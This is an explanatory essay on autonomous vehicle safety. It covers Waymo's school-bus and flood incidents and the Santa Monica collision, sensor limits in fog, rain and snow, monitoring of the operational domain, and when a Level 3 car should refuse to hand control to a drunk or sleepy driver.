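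The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, describes another incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A westbound bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

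The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped, and it moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. Remote assistance is supposed to help when the car is unsure, but here it removed a restriction the car was already obeying. One safeguard would be to let agents tell the car to wait, but not to pass, while its cameras still show an extended stop arm. But a car that mistook another object for a stop arm might then wait indefinitely.

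The monthly figures support Waymo's January claim of "material improvement", but they don't show that the update solved the problem. Austin recorded 19 passes in roughly the first three months of the school year, or about six a month. It recorded four or five in the two months after the update, though those months included the winter holiday. Another followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

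On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while about eight school months passed between the update and the query. Even if the monthly number of incidents had fallen by 70%, most would still have happened after the update.

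Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, because police issue one only if somebody records the pass and reports it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The query remains open and could lead to another recall.

### The request to stop during school runs

In its letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating in the district while students were getting on and off buses, until it had finished its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo "refused to cease operations". The district repeated its request in January.

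Such a pause would have been simple to encode. It would have required the district's boundary, the school calendar and two blocks of hours, and the cars would not have had to recognize buses. Like California's freeway ban, it would have restricted far more driving than the fault affected, because it would have stopped trips even on streets with no bus nearby.

Blad describes both districts as asking Waymo not to offer rides during those hours. The car on East Oltorf Street was empty, so a ban on rides alone would not have kept it off the road, but a ban on driverless operation would have.

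Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended its cars by saying that they safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and performed better around buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he also praised the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

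Those totals do not show that Waymo's cars were safer, because there are far more human drivers. At 10,000 violations a year, human drivers would commit about 5,000 in half a school year, while Waymo's cars committed about 24. Waymo's rate would be lower only if its cars made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped school bus in Austin. If human violations had already fallen well below 10,000 a year, that share would have to be larger. Waymo has the data to calculate its own rate, but Peña's statement did not include it.

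Even if Waymo's cars did better on average than human drivers, that would not settle whether the company should pause them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when there is proof that its computer driver keeps breaking a road rule. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. In the autonomy profile, that would mean removing level 3 during school runs and keeping level 2. Waymo would have had to pay the drivers, but the service could have continued with someone in the car who could see the stop arm directly.

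### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street.

Federal accounts differ on what hid the girl from view. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the collision, says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car, says she got out of the last of five vehicles queued at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front.

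The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. An adjacent school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance a car covers in about 1.6 seconds at that speed. A planner that follows the mapped speed limits exactly may speed up at such a boundary, although children are equally likely to run into the road on either side of it.

Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. It also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Peer review of a model does not verify its estimate for a particular crash, and Blad's report mentions no check of the 14 mph figure by anyone outside Waymo.

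Even if that figure is right, it covers only what happened after the girl came into view. The comparison puts the human driver in "this same situation", presumably at 17 mph. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. For the Waymo, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253. This is more than 15² = 225, so a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. For Waymo's imagined human driver, the amount is 17² − 14² = 93. If that driver had approached at 11 mph, the impact would have been at about 5 mph (√(121 − 93) ≈ 5.3), slightly below the upper figure of 6 mph that Waymo gives for its own car. The calculation leaves out the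 shorter distance a slower car covers before its brakes act, which would reduce these speeds further. It also doesn't account for a slower car arriving later, when the girl would have been somewhere else in the road.

NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, covers the car's approach as well as its braking. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas". When the NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. It expected its separate investigation of the Austin buses to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.

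## Weather and the limits of perception

A car can look up the hours of a school zone, but to obey a limit on fog, it has to measure the fog with sensors that fog impairs. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Bad weather affects each sensor differently.

### What fog, rain, snow and glare do to the sensors

In fog, a camera loses contrast. Droplets scatter away part of the light coming from a distant object, and they scatter daylight into the camera in its place. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several densities of fog, uses a standard model of this effect:

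*I* = *J* · *T* + *A* · (1 − *T*), where *T* = e^(−β*d*)

*I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* is the object's brightness in clear air and *A* is the brightness of the fog. *T* is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls exponentially with the distance *d*, at a rate β that is larger in denser fog. If β is 0.03 per metre, a meteorological visibility of about 100 metres, an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 metres, 22% at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres.

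Lidar supplies its own light, but that light has to cross the fog twice. If the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens daylight, the echo from an object 50 metres away has 5% of its clear-weather strength, and the echo from 100 metres has 0.25%. Droplets just in front of the sensor also reflect part of each pulse. In dense fog, this backscatter can fill the space near the car with false points while a truck farther away stays hidden.

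Radar works far better than lidar in fog because its wavelength is longer. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 micrometres, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Lidar typically works at 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres, and fog droplets scatter light of those wavelengths strongly. But radar gives a coarser picture, so it may detect something ahead without showing whether it is a pedestrian or a signpost.

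Raindrops can be several millimetres across, so the argument from wavelength does not apply to a downpour. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) still cites studies that found rain and fog have negligible effects on radar and moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. Its rain simulation removes distant lidar points and adds false ones close to the car but, like *FogDrive*, leaves the radar signal unchanged. Neither dataset can therefore show how well a car that depends on radar would drive in the heaviest rain.

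*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) tested how well software finds objects in lidar scans from two winter datasets, one recorded in extreme conditions. Detection sometimes improved as the snow fell more heavily, because the difficulty of the objects mattered more than the weather. For example, a half-hidden car in light snow may be harder to find than a fully visible one in a blizzard. A limit on self-driving based only on snowfall rate would not account for this. Snow on the ground also covers lane markings and makes the road slippery.

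Glare mainly affects cameras. A low sun can wash out part of the image, and at night a wet road reflects headlights and shop signs. Sunlight also adds some noise to lidar but has little effect on radar.

### How fast a car may drive with limited visibility

A car whose sensors have lost range can often continue at a lower speed. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the time before the brakes act, *a* its deceleration and *R* the distance at which it detects an obstacle. It travels *vt* before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it can stop in time only if

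*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*

With *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 4 m/s² and *R* = 50 m, the limit is √404 − 2, or about 18.1 m/s (65 km/h). The table gives the limits for other distances, and for a slippery road where the car can brake only half as hard.

| Detection range | Limit at 4 m/s² | Limit at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 68 km/h |
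| 50 m | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 19 km/h |

On a street where traffic moves at 40 km/h, a range of 50 metres doesn't slow the car, and a range of 20 metres barely does if the road has good grip. On a freeway where traffic moves at 100 km/h, a range of 50 metres limits the car to 65 km/h while faster vehicles come up behind. A designer could therefore set a minimum acceptable speed for each type of road, say 15 km/h for streets and 70 km/h for freeways. The car would slow to the speed the formula gives, but if that speed is below the minimum, the autonomy profile κ would remove unsupervised driving from that road. Fog that cuts the range to 50 metres would then rule out unsupervised driving on the freeway but not on the street.

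Handing control to a person may not help. A driver who can see no farther than the car can, and who takes 1.5 seconds to react, would have to stay below about 54 km/h on the same freeway.

The formula assumes the obstacle is stationary. If an identical car is approaching in the same lane, both have to stop within the 50 metres between them, so each has 25 metres and the limit falls from 65 to 44 km/h. The formula also assumes a clear view. In Santa Monica, queued vehicles hid the girl until she stepped out, so sensor range hardly mattered. Near parked or queued cars, *R* should be the distance to the nearest place somebody could emerge from.

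A single detection range *R* is a simplification, because a car may detect a truck at 80 metres but a person in dark clothing at 30. Even at 30 metres, it will sometimes miss that person. If each measurement had a 50% chance of success and the misses were independent, ten measurements in a second would all fail about once in 1,000 times. In fog, the misses are not independent, because whatever hid the person in one measurement is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A cautious designer would set *R* at the distance where the car almost always detects the hardest-to-detect object it must stop for.

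### The weather limits operators state

In bad weather, Waymo relies more on slowing its cars than on prohibiting them from driving. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's utilities commission in January, includes all rain and fog in the cars' operating domain for the state. The cars tend to slow down as either gets heavier, which Waymo says helps them respond to other traffic, which usually slows down too. Waymo rules out driverless operation only when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Waymo (2026) used the same wording in August.

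This limit applies to snow on the road, so a car could drive itself through heavy snowfall as long as the flakes melted on the asphalt. That is reasonable if detection depends less on falling snow than on the objects being detected. But Waymo still has to define "widespread" with a number, such as the share of the lane that snow covers.

Waymo may temporarily restrict its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. It may pause service during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

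Other companies had narrower permits in May 2025. The California DMV listed Zoox's cars as approved for "clear conditions, light rain and fog", though it is unclear whether "light" also applies to the fog. WeRide, a Chinese company, could operate only by day, in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions. WeRide's cars were limited to 50 mph, and Zoox's to 45 mph in San Francisco. Regulators may have changed these limits since.

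Companies also avoid bad weather by choosing where to operate. At the start of December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis served only Texas and Florida, and Waymo's northernmost service area was Denver, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

### How a car notices that it has left its domain

A weather limit works only if the car or its operator notices when the weather has crossed it. Engineers call this runtime monitoring of the operational design domain, and it can start before the trip. Waymo follows forecasts, official alerts and live weather reports, and can keep its cars off the road in response. But a forecast covers a whole district, so it can miss fog that fills only one valley.

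On the road, the car checks its own sensors. Dirt on a lens shows up as a blurred patch that stays in place while the scene moves. Loss of range is harder to notice, but the car can look for it by comparing lidar echoes with the map. If the map shows a large building 80 metres ahead and the lidar receives hardly any echoes from it, the range has probably fallen below 80 metres. The planner can use this figure as *R* in the stopping formula, but it will overestimate the range for pedestrians, who are much harder to detect than a building.

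The next check is on the software that interprets the sensor data, because a neural network may label objects confidently in a scene unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection techniques look for such scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a car can need them even inside its approved domain, because the network has learned only an approximation of that domain. For example, neon reflections covering the road at night may confuse the network even when the rain, speed and location are all within limits.

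A monitor can compare the weather and the vehicle's speed and position with limits that engineers specified, or compare the incoming data with the network's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses camera-based aircraft landing as its test case, points out that the boundaries used in these two checks do not always coincide. A car that runs only one check can miss a problem that the other would detect.

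Both methods have weaknesses. Limits written in advance rarely capture how conditions combine. Light rain and a low sun may each be harmless, but together they can cause strong glare off the road. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls such interactions almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather, and proposes deriving the limits from recorded data. It excludes neural-network detectors because each would need its own training, safety evidence and operational domain.

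The monitor compares its estimates with thresholds, but crossing one need not end the trip. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and switches the vehicle to a reduced form of driving before normal driving becomes unsafe. As fog thickens, a car might slow down, then avoid freeways, and finally look for a place to stop.

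When conditions hover around a single threshold, a car can repeatedly lose and regain permission to drive itself. If the car needs visibility of at least 50 metres, and successive readings are 52, 49, 51, 48 and 53, its permission changes four times. Engineers prevent this by using separate thresholds for losing and regaining permission. If the car loses permission below 50 metres and regains it only after visibility has stayed above 80 metres for ten minutes, the same readings change its permission only once.

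Switching in and out of the domain is more dangerous when nobody notices it. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle near the edge of its domain could cross that edge many times undetected. Outside the domain, it might still be able to drive but not to bring itself to a safe stop. Nothing would seem wrong until a fault occurred, and a safe stop could then depend on luck.

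### False alarms and missed alarms

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the response to a domain exit into steps, using automated trucks that run between freight hubs as its example. The truck must measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they put it outside its domain, and carry out the manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work about 97% of the time.

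Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 hours, 50 of them in dense fog. Its monitor misses 5% of the foggy hours and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. It catches 47.5 foggy hours, misses 2.5 and wrongly restricts the cars for 199 hours, so about four in five hours under restriction are unnecessary.

A more sensitive threshold might cut misses to 1% but raise false alarms to 6%. The cars would then drive through only half an hour of undetected fog but would lose 597 clear hours. This might be worthwhile on a freeway, where a missed alarm could lead to a high-speed crash, but probably not on a quiet street, where a car would be driving slowly anyway.

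*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests that operators track how often their vehicles fail to detect snowfall, as an ongoing safety check. The vehicle's own log can't show this, because when the vehicle misses snow, the log looks like that of an ordinary drive. Operators need a second source, such as roadside weather stations or people who review the video. Weather stations are sparse, so they work better for checking detection of a county-wide snowstorm than of water in one underpass.

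### The car that drove into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Government Technology reported that cars had got stuck in Phoenix with passengers inside in September 2025, and that Waymo paused service there for three days.

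According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems that could operate without a driver. In the terms of the trucking example, the response failed even though the measurement worked. A sensor with a longer range would have detected the same water sooner, but the car might still have driven in.

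A car should slow down for a puddle rather than stop, because stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk a collision from behind. The software therefore has to distinguish a puddle from a flood, which depends largely on the water's depth.

### Why depth is hard to perceive

Water five centimetres deep can look the same from a car as water fifty centimetres deep. A camera records the surface, which often reflects the sky. A lidar pulse that hits calm water at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the car, leaving the same gap in the scan at any depth. Radar waves at 77 GHz do not penetrate water far enough to reach the road.

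A car can try to work out the depth of water on the road indirectly. If its map stores the height of the road surface, it can compare the height at the water's edge with the height at the lowest point ahead. If the edge is 12.4 metres above sea level and the lowest point is at 11.8, still water would be 60 centimetres deep there. The car could also check how far the water comes up the wheels of any other vehicles crossing.

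Both methods assume that the road under the water is intact. Water that looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement, a stalled vehicle or a fast current, according to AccuWeather. A current can push a car sideways at a depth that would be safe to cross in still water, so knowing the correct depth is not enough to decide whether to cross.

### From a temporary restriction to a software update

Waymo first responded on the day of the accident, when it barred every affected vehicle from driving in additional conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and map changes. Such a restriction needs only a forecast and a list of vulnerable roads, so the car does not have to judge the water's depth. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company was still developing the final remedy when it filed its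 report on 6 May.

The restriction did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. One car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Another repeatedly tried to get through flooded streets before leaving its passenger, a reporter for the city's newspaper, stranded. Waymo said one vehicle needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

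This could have happened in at least two ways even with the restriction in force. Waymo had written it for higher-speed roads, so a car could comply and still encounter deep water on a slower street. The downpour itself also prompted the flash flood warning, so a control triggered by the warning would have come too late for cars already in the rain.

Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, in some cases briefly. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) states that the company withdrew all 3,791 vehicles nationwide, but AccuWeather reported at the time that Waymo's other markets were operating normally. That number is how many vehicles were recalled, and Waymo could carry out the recall without taking them off the road.

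San Antonio waited longest for Waymo's service to resume. It had been due back in mid-May, but passengers could not ride again until September. By then Waymo had made its weather alerts respond faster to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and route around it. On 14 October it opened the service to everyone in the city, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo said it had fixed the flooding problems.

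Five weeks later, on 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked it in advance and already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents involving machines. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., but by then one car was blocking a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city.

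These cars seem to have made a different mistake from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that they were apparently unable or unwilling to drive through the water. If they were unwilling, the update may have made them more cautious about floods without ensuring that they stopped clear of traffic, but two cars in one storm are too few to establish this.

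Waymo's app told riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". A break in the rain would not be enough, so Waymo was in effect using separate thresholds for stopping and restarting service across a whole city.

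## Handing control to an impaired person

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving its owner home from a wedding where he has had six drinks. Its system works only on freeways, so he would normally take over at his exit, ten kilometres ahead. Basich and colleagues describe an ethical limit under which the car must not hand him control.

### Why the driver's fitness matters

The argument for this limit has five steps:

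1. While the system is engaged, it controls the car, and the company behind it is responsible for how it drives.
2. A handover transfers control to a person, along with much of the blame if the car then crashes.
3. It is wrong to transfer a dangerous task to someone who cannot do it, because that person and others may get hurt. It is also unfair to blame people for failing at something they were unable to do.
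4. A person who is drunk, asleep or very drowsy may be unable to drive safely.
5. The system may therefore hand over only to a person who is able to drive.

The point about blame is the weaker half of step 3. The owner chose to drink knowing the car might need him, so he deserves some blame if he crashes. But a cyclist at the bottom of the exit ramp had no say in that choice. The danger to her is enough to support the conclusion, and the owner's consent to the handover does not reduce it.

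The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, drew up 20 rules. One requires manufacturers to design vehicles so that an abrupt handover is almost never necessary. Another requires the vehicle to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency. The commission adds that the vehicle should keep control if there is no time to hand over. These rules concern time rather than sobriety, but a driver who needs hours to sober up will not be ready to take over at his exit, however early the car alerts him.

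### Objections to refusing a handover

The same commission holds that tired people must keep the right to decide whether to get into their cars, and it objects to technical systems whose commands must be obeyed. One of its examples is a car that will not start until the driver has taken a break, which it thinks may be a matter for legislatures. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, explains in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* why nobody should be forced to give up control of their car.

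This objection is stronger against a car that locks its controls than against one that does not ask for help. If the car passes the owner's exit and parks at a service area, he loses some time but can still take the wheel. Removing level 0 from the autonomy profile κ has only this milder effect, because κ limits what the planner may choose and does not disable the steering wheel. Locking the wheel needs a stronger justification, since a sober person whom the car misjudged could do nothing to avoid a crash. For drunk drivers, a lock would at least enforce an existing ban. Tiredness has no equivalent of the blood alcohol limit, so the case for locking out a tired driver is weaker.

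Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, tries to weigh the driver's autonomy by calculation. The program uses the distance to the car in front, position in the lane and speed to score both the duty to prevent a crash and the effect on the driver's autonomy, then combines the two into a single score. The car should take control from the driver at 6 or more and should not below 5, with a grey area in between. It may hand control back once the score has fallen below 5. In a simulated run with varying readings, the results supported taking control in 61 of 308 samples, or about 20%.

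All three readings describe only the car's motion, not the driver. If a drunk driver drifts across his lane at 70 mph, close behind another car, the program takes over. After steadying the car, it calculates that the risk is now low and may return control to him.

Any system that assesses drivers will misjudge some of them. Even sober, rested drivers differ in how well they take over. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the individual ability that most determined whether people avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A car that refused everyone with below-average working memory would exclude licensed drivers who cope well in ordinary traffic. Giving everyone more time to take over would probably help these drivers without excluding them.

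Assessing drivers also requires monitoring them. Under the German rules, a vehicle's keeper and users decide whether anyone else gets its data, and they must have a realistic alternative to agreeing. A car could largely comply by analysing camera images on board and then deleting them. But the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also wants vehicles to record who was responsible for control, especially during handovers. Storing the car's assessment of the driver but not the video would satisfy both demands, though a driver who disputed the assessment would have no images to use as evidence.

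Sometimes it is also dangerous for the car to keep control. If fog has become too thick for the sensors, a slightly tired driver may be safer than the system. The argument above does not forbid a handover to someone who drives only a little worse than usual, but it does forbid one to the wedding guest, so his car would have to stop in the fog. It is better to deal with this before departure, when the car can still decline the trip or choose a route that doesn't require him to drive.

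### Who is responsible when a handover fails

According to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, automated driving shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Where a driver can still overrule the system, the vehicle must always show which of them is in control. The stored record is meant to show afterwards who was in control.

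An accurate record of a handover can still mislead if it omits the driver's condition. For example, a record might show that the car issued a takeover request at 22:14:00, the driver pressed the button at 22:14:08, and the car hit a barrier at 22:14:12. It would show that a human was driving for the last four seconds, but not that he had been asleep until 22:14:05. To judge him fairly, an investigator would also need to know what the car had detected about his condition and how much warning it could have given.

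The driver and the manufacturer can both be at fault, the driver for getting drunk and the manufacturer for selling a car that hands control to drunk people. A manufacturer has little defence if its car detected that the driver was drunk and still asked him to take over. But a manufacturer that fitted no monitor could plead that it had no way of knowing. If monitors are optional, manufacturers therefore have a reason to leave them out, which is one argument for a legal duty to monitor drivers.

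### Experiments with drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers

Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator with a placebo and at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05% and 0.08%. The drivers did a simple side task while the car drove itself. At 0.08%, the legal limit in most US states, they took longer to resume driving and did worse on several measures of speed control and steering. At 0.05%, fewer measures got worse, and the differences were not statistically reliable. An experiment with 36 people can easily miss a modest effect, so this result does not establish that 0.05% is safe.

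*Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies, all but one conducted in simulators, and found few on takeovers. The studies of manual driving offer some clues. Yadav and Velaga tested drivers' responses when pedestrians or parked vehicles suddenly crossed their path, and found that the probability of a crash rose in proportion to the driver's blood alcohol. Harrison and Fillmore found that sober drivers slowed down when given a second task, but drunk drivers did not. A takeover is also sudden and requires people to attend to several things at once.

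The evidence on sleep comes from *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025). The study's 24 volunteers had slept about four hours the night before. On three evening drives, a simulated car reclined the seat and gave them 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. It then raised the seat and told them to take over within 30 seconds, sounding a tone every 5 seconds. For comparison, they also took over after five minutes awake listening to a podcast.

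The stage of sleep drivers woke from affected their performance, but the length of the nap made little difference. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages, N2 and N3, than when they had stayed awake. But takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage, N1, and the increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. A driver can therefore press the button fairly promptly and still drive badly, so a prompt response to a takeover request is a poor test of fitness. The takeover happened on a straight road with no other traffic, which is easier than many real ones would be.

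Tomzig and colleagues advise either not waking people from stage N2 or N3 sleep to drive or giving them time to recover. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. At 100 km/h, a car covers 25 to 33 kilometres in that time. The car could wake its driver that far before a known exit, but not before unexpected fog.

Supervising a self-driving car can also impair a fit driver. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, nodded off more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove. A check at the start of the trip would have missed this impairment.

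A distracted driver recovers much faster than a drunk one. When researchers cut the automation in a simulator without warning, few drivers with 2 seconds before a hazard got past it safely, but most with 5 or 8 seconds did. Full attention takes longer to return. In road tests where a hidden human did the driving, it could take people at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they would in normal driving.

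### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that somebody is available to drive. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. If the car has detected fewer than two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, it must warn the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

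The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If nobody responds, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request started before beginning this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe fault. If a driver passes out just after the car has confirmed that he is available, the car might take about 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) to begin stopping. It is still driving itself during that time, so the delay matters only if he has to take over sooner.

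For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the most the rule allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 96 metres. The request must therefore come at least 374 metres ahead.

These checks would probably catch the wedding guest if he fell asleep, but he would pass them if he were only drunk, because he could still blink, turn his head and press a button. If he woke to a takeover request, he might have only a third as long to take control as Tomzig and colleagues gave their sleeping participants.

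### How a car judges fitness, and how often it would be wrong

Driver monitoring usually relies on an infrared camera facing the driver. Software estimates drowsiness from how often and how long the eyes close, where the driver is looking and how the head moves. Some systems also detect erratic steering, but a Level 3 car must detect impairment before the person starts to steer. Looking away from the road is not a sign of impairment at Level 3, because the driver is allowed to do so. Alcohol is harder than sleepiness to recognize in a face. A breath or touch sensor can measure it more directly, but will not detect a tired driver.

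Some plausible signs of alertness can be misleading. After people woke from N2 or N3 sleep, Tomzig and colleagues recorded more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep, but also a faster heart rate, which they think may be due to stress. A monitor that treated a fast pulse as a sign of alertness would rate the drivers who had just been in deeper sleep as the most alert.

In 2021, the US Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers without their having to do anything, and prevents or limits driving. The deadline for a final rule was November 2024. In January 2024, NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments before the agency has drafted a rule, and then missed the deadline.

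Impaired drivers are rare enough that most of a monitor's alerts could be false. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of impaired drivers and wrongly flags 5% of fit ones (both rates are invented). The table shows what would happen over 10,000 trips for different shares of impaired drivers.

| Share of drivers impaired | Correct alerts | False alerts | Impaired drivers missed | Share of alerts that are false |
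|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 85% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 33% |

The bottom row might describe the roads around bars at closing time. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the top row. Dong and colleagues cite 147 million instances of drunk driving in the United States in 2018, less than one per licensed driver. A sober person who made 500 trips in a year would get about 25 false alerts.

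A second test for flagged drivers would reduce false alerts. If a breath test detected 95% of the impaired drivers it was given and wrongly flagged 1% of the fit ones, the middle row would fall to about 86 correct alerts and 5 false ones. However, the two tests together would miss about 14 impaired drivers instead of 10. This calculation assumes that alcohol is the only cause of impairment, since a breath test would clear a sober driver who was falling asleep.

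### Putting fitness into the plan

The planner can follow the ethical limit only if its state includes the driver's fitness, alongside position, time and weather. The autonomy profile can then depend on fitness, most simply by removing level 0 whenever the driver may be unfit.

That does not go far enough. A drunk person cannot reliably approve manoeuvres at level 1 or supervise the car at level 2 either. If κ(*s*, *a*) lists the levels allowed with a fit driver, the list for a doubtful one should be

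κ(*s*, *a*) ∩ {3}

This keeps level 3 where κ already allowed it and removes every other level. On a road where κ returns {0, 1, 2, 3}, the car may continue alone. On a road where κ returns {0, 1, 2}, perhaps because the system is not yet reliable enough without supervision, no level remains. If a designer removed only level 0, the car could continue on the second road with a drunk supervisor.

Somebody still has to decide how much doubt is too much. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is impaired, *H* the expected harm if an impaired person drives, and *R* the expected cost of managing without the driver, by a detour or a stop. If a fit driver adds no risk, refusing the handover is better when

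*p* × *H* > *R*, or *p* > *R*/*H*

If *H* is 100 times *R*, the car should refuse at any probability above 1%. In the middle row of the table, 15% of flagged drivers are impaired, so the car should refuse them all, even though most of the alerts are false. If managing without the driver means stopping in fog on a freeway, *R* may be ten times as large, which raises the threshold to 10%. In the top row, fewer than 2% of flagged drivers are impaired, so a single alert would justify a detour but not a dangerous stop.

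This brings a trade-off back into a supposedly hard constraint. Once the state records the driver as unfit, no time saving can restore level 0, but the threshold for recording the driver as unfit depends on costs.

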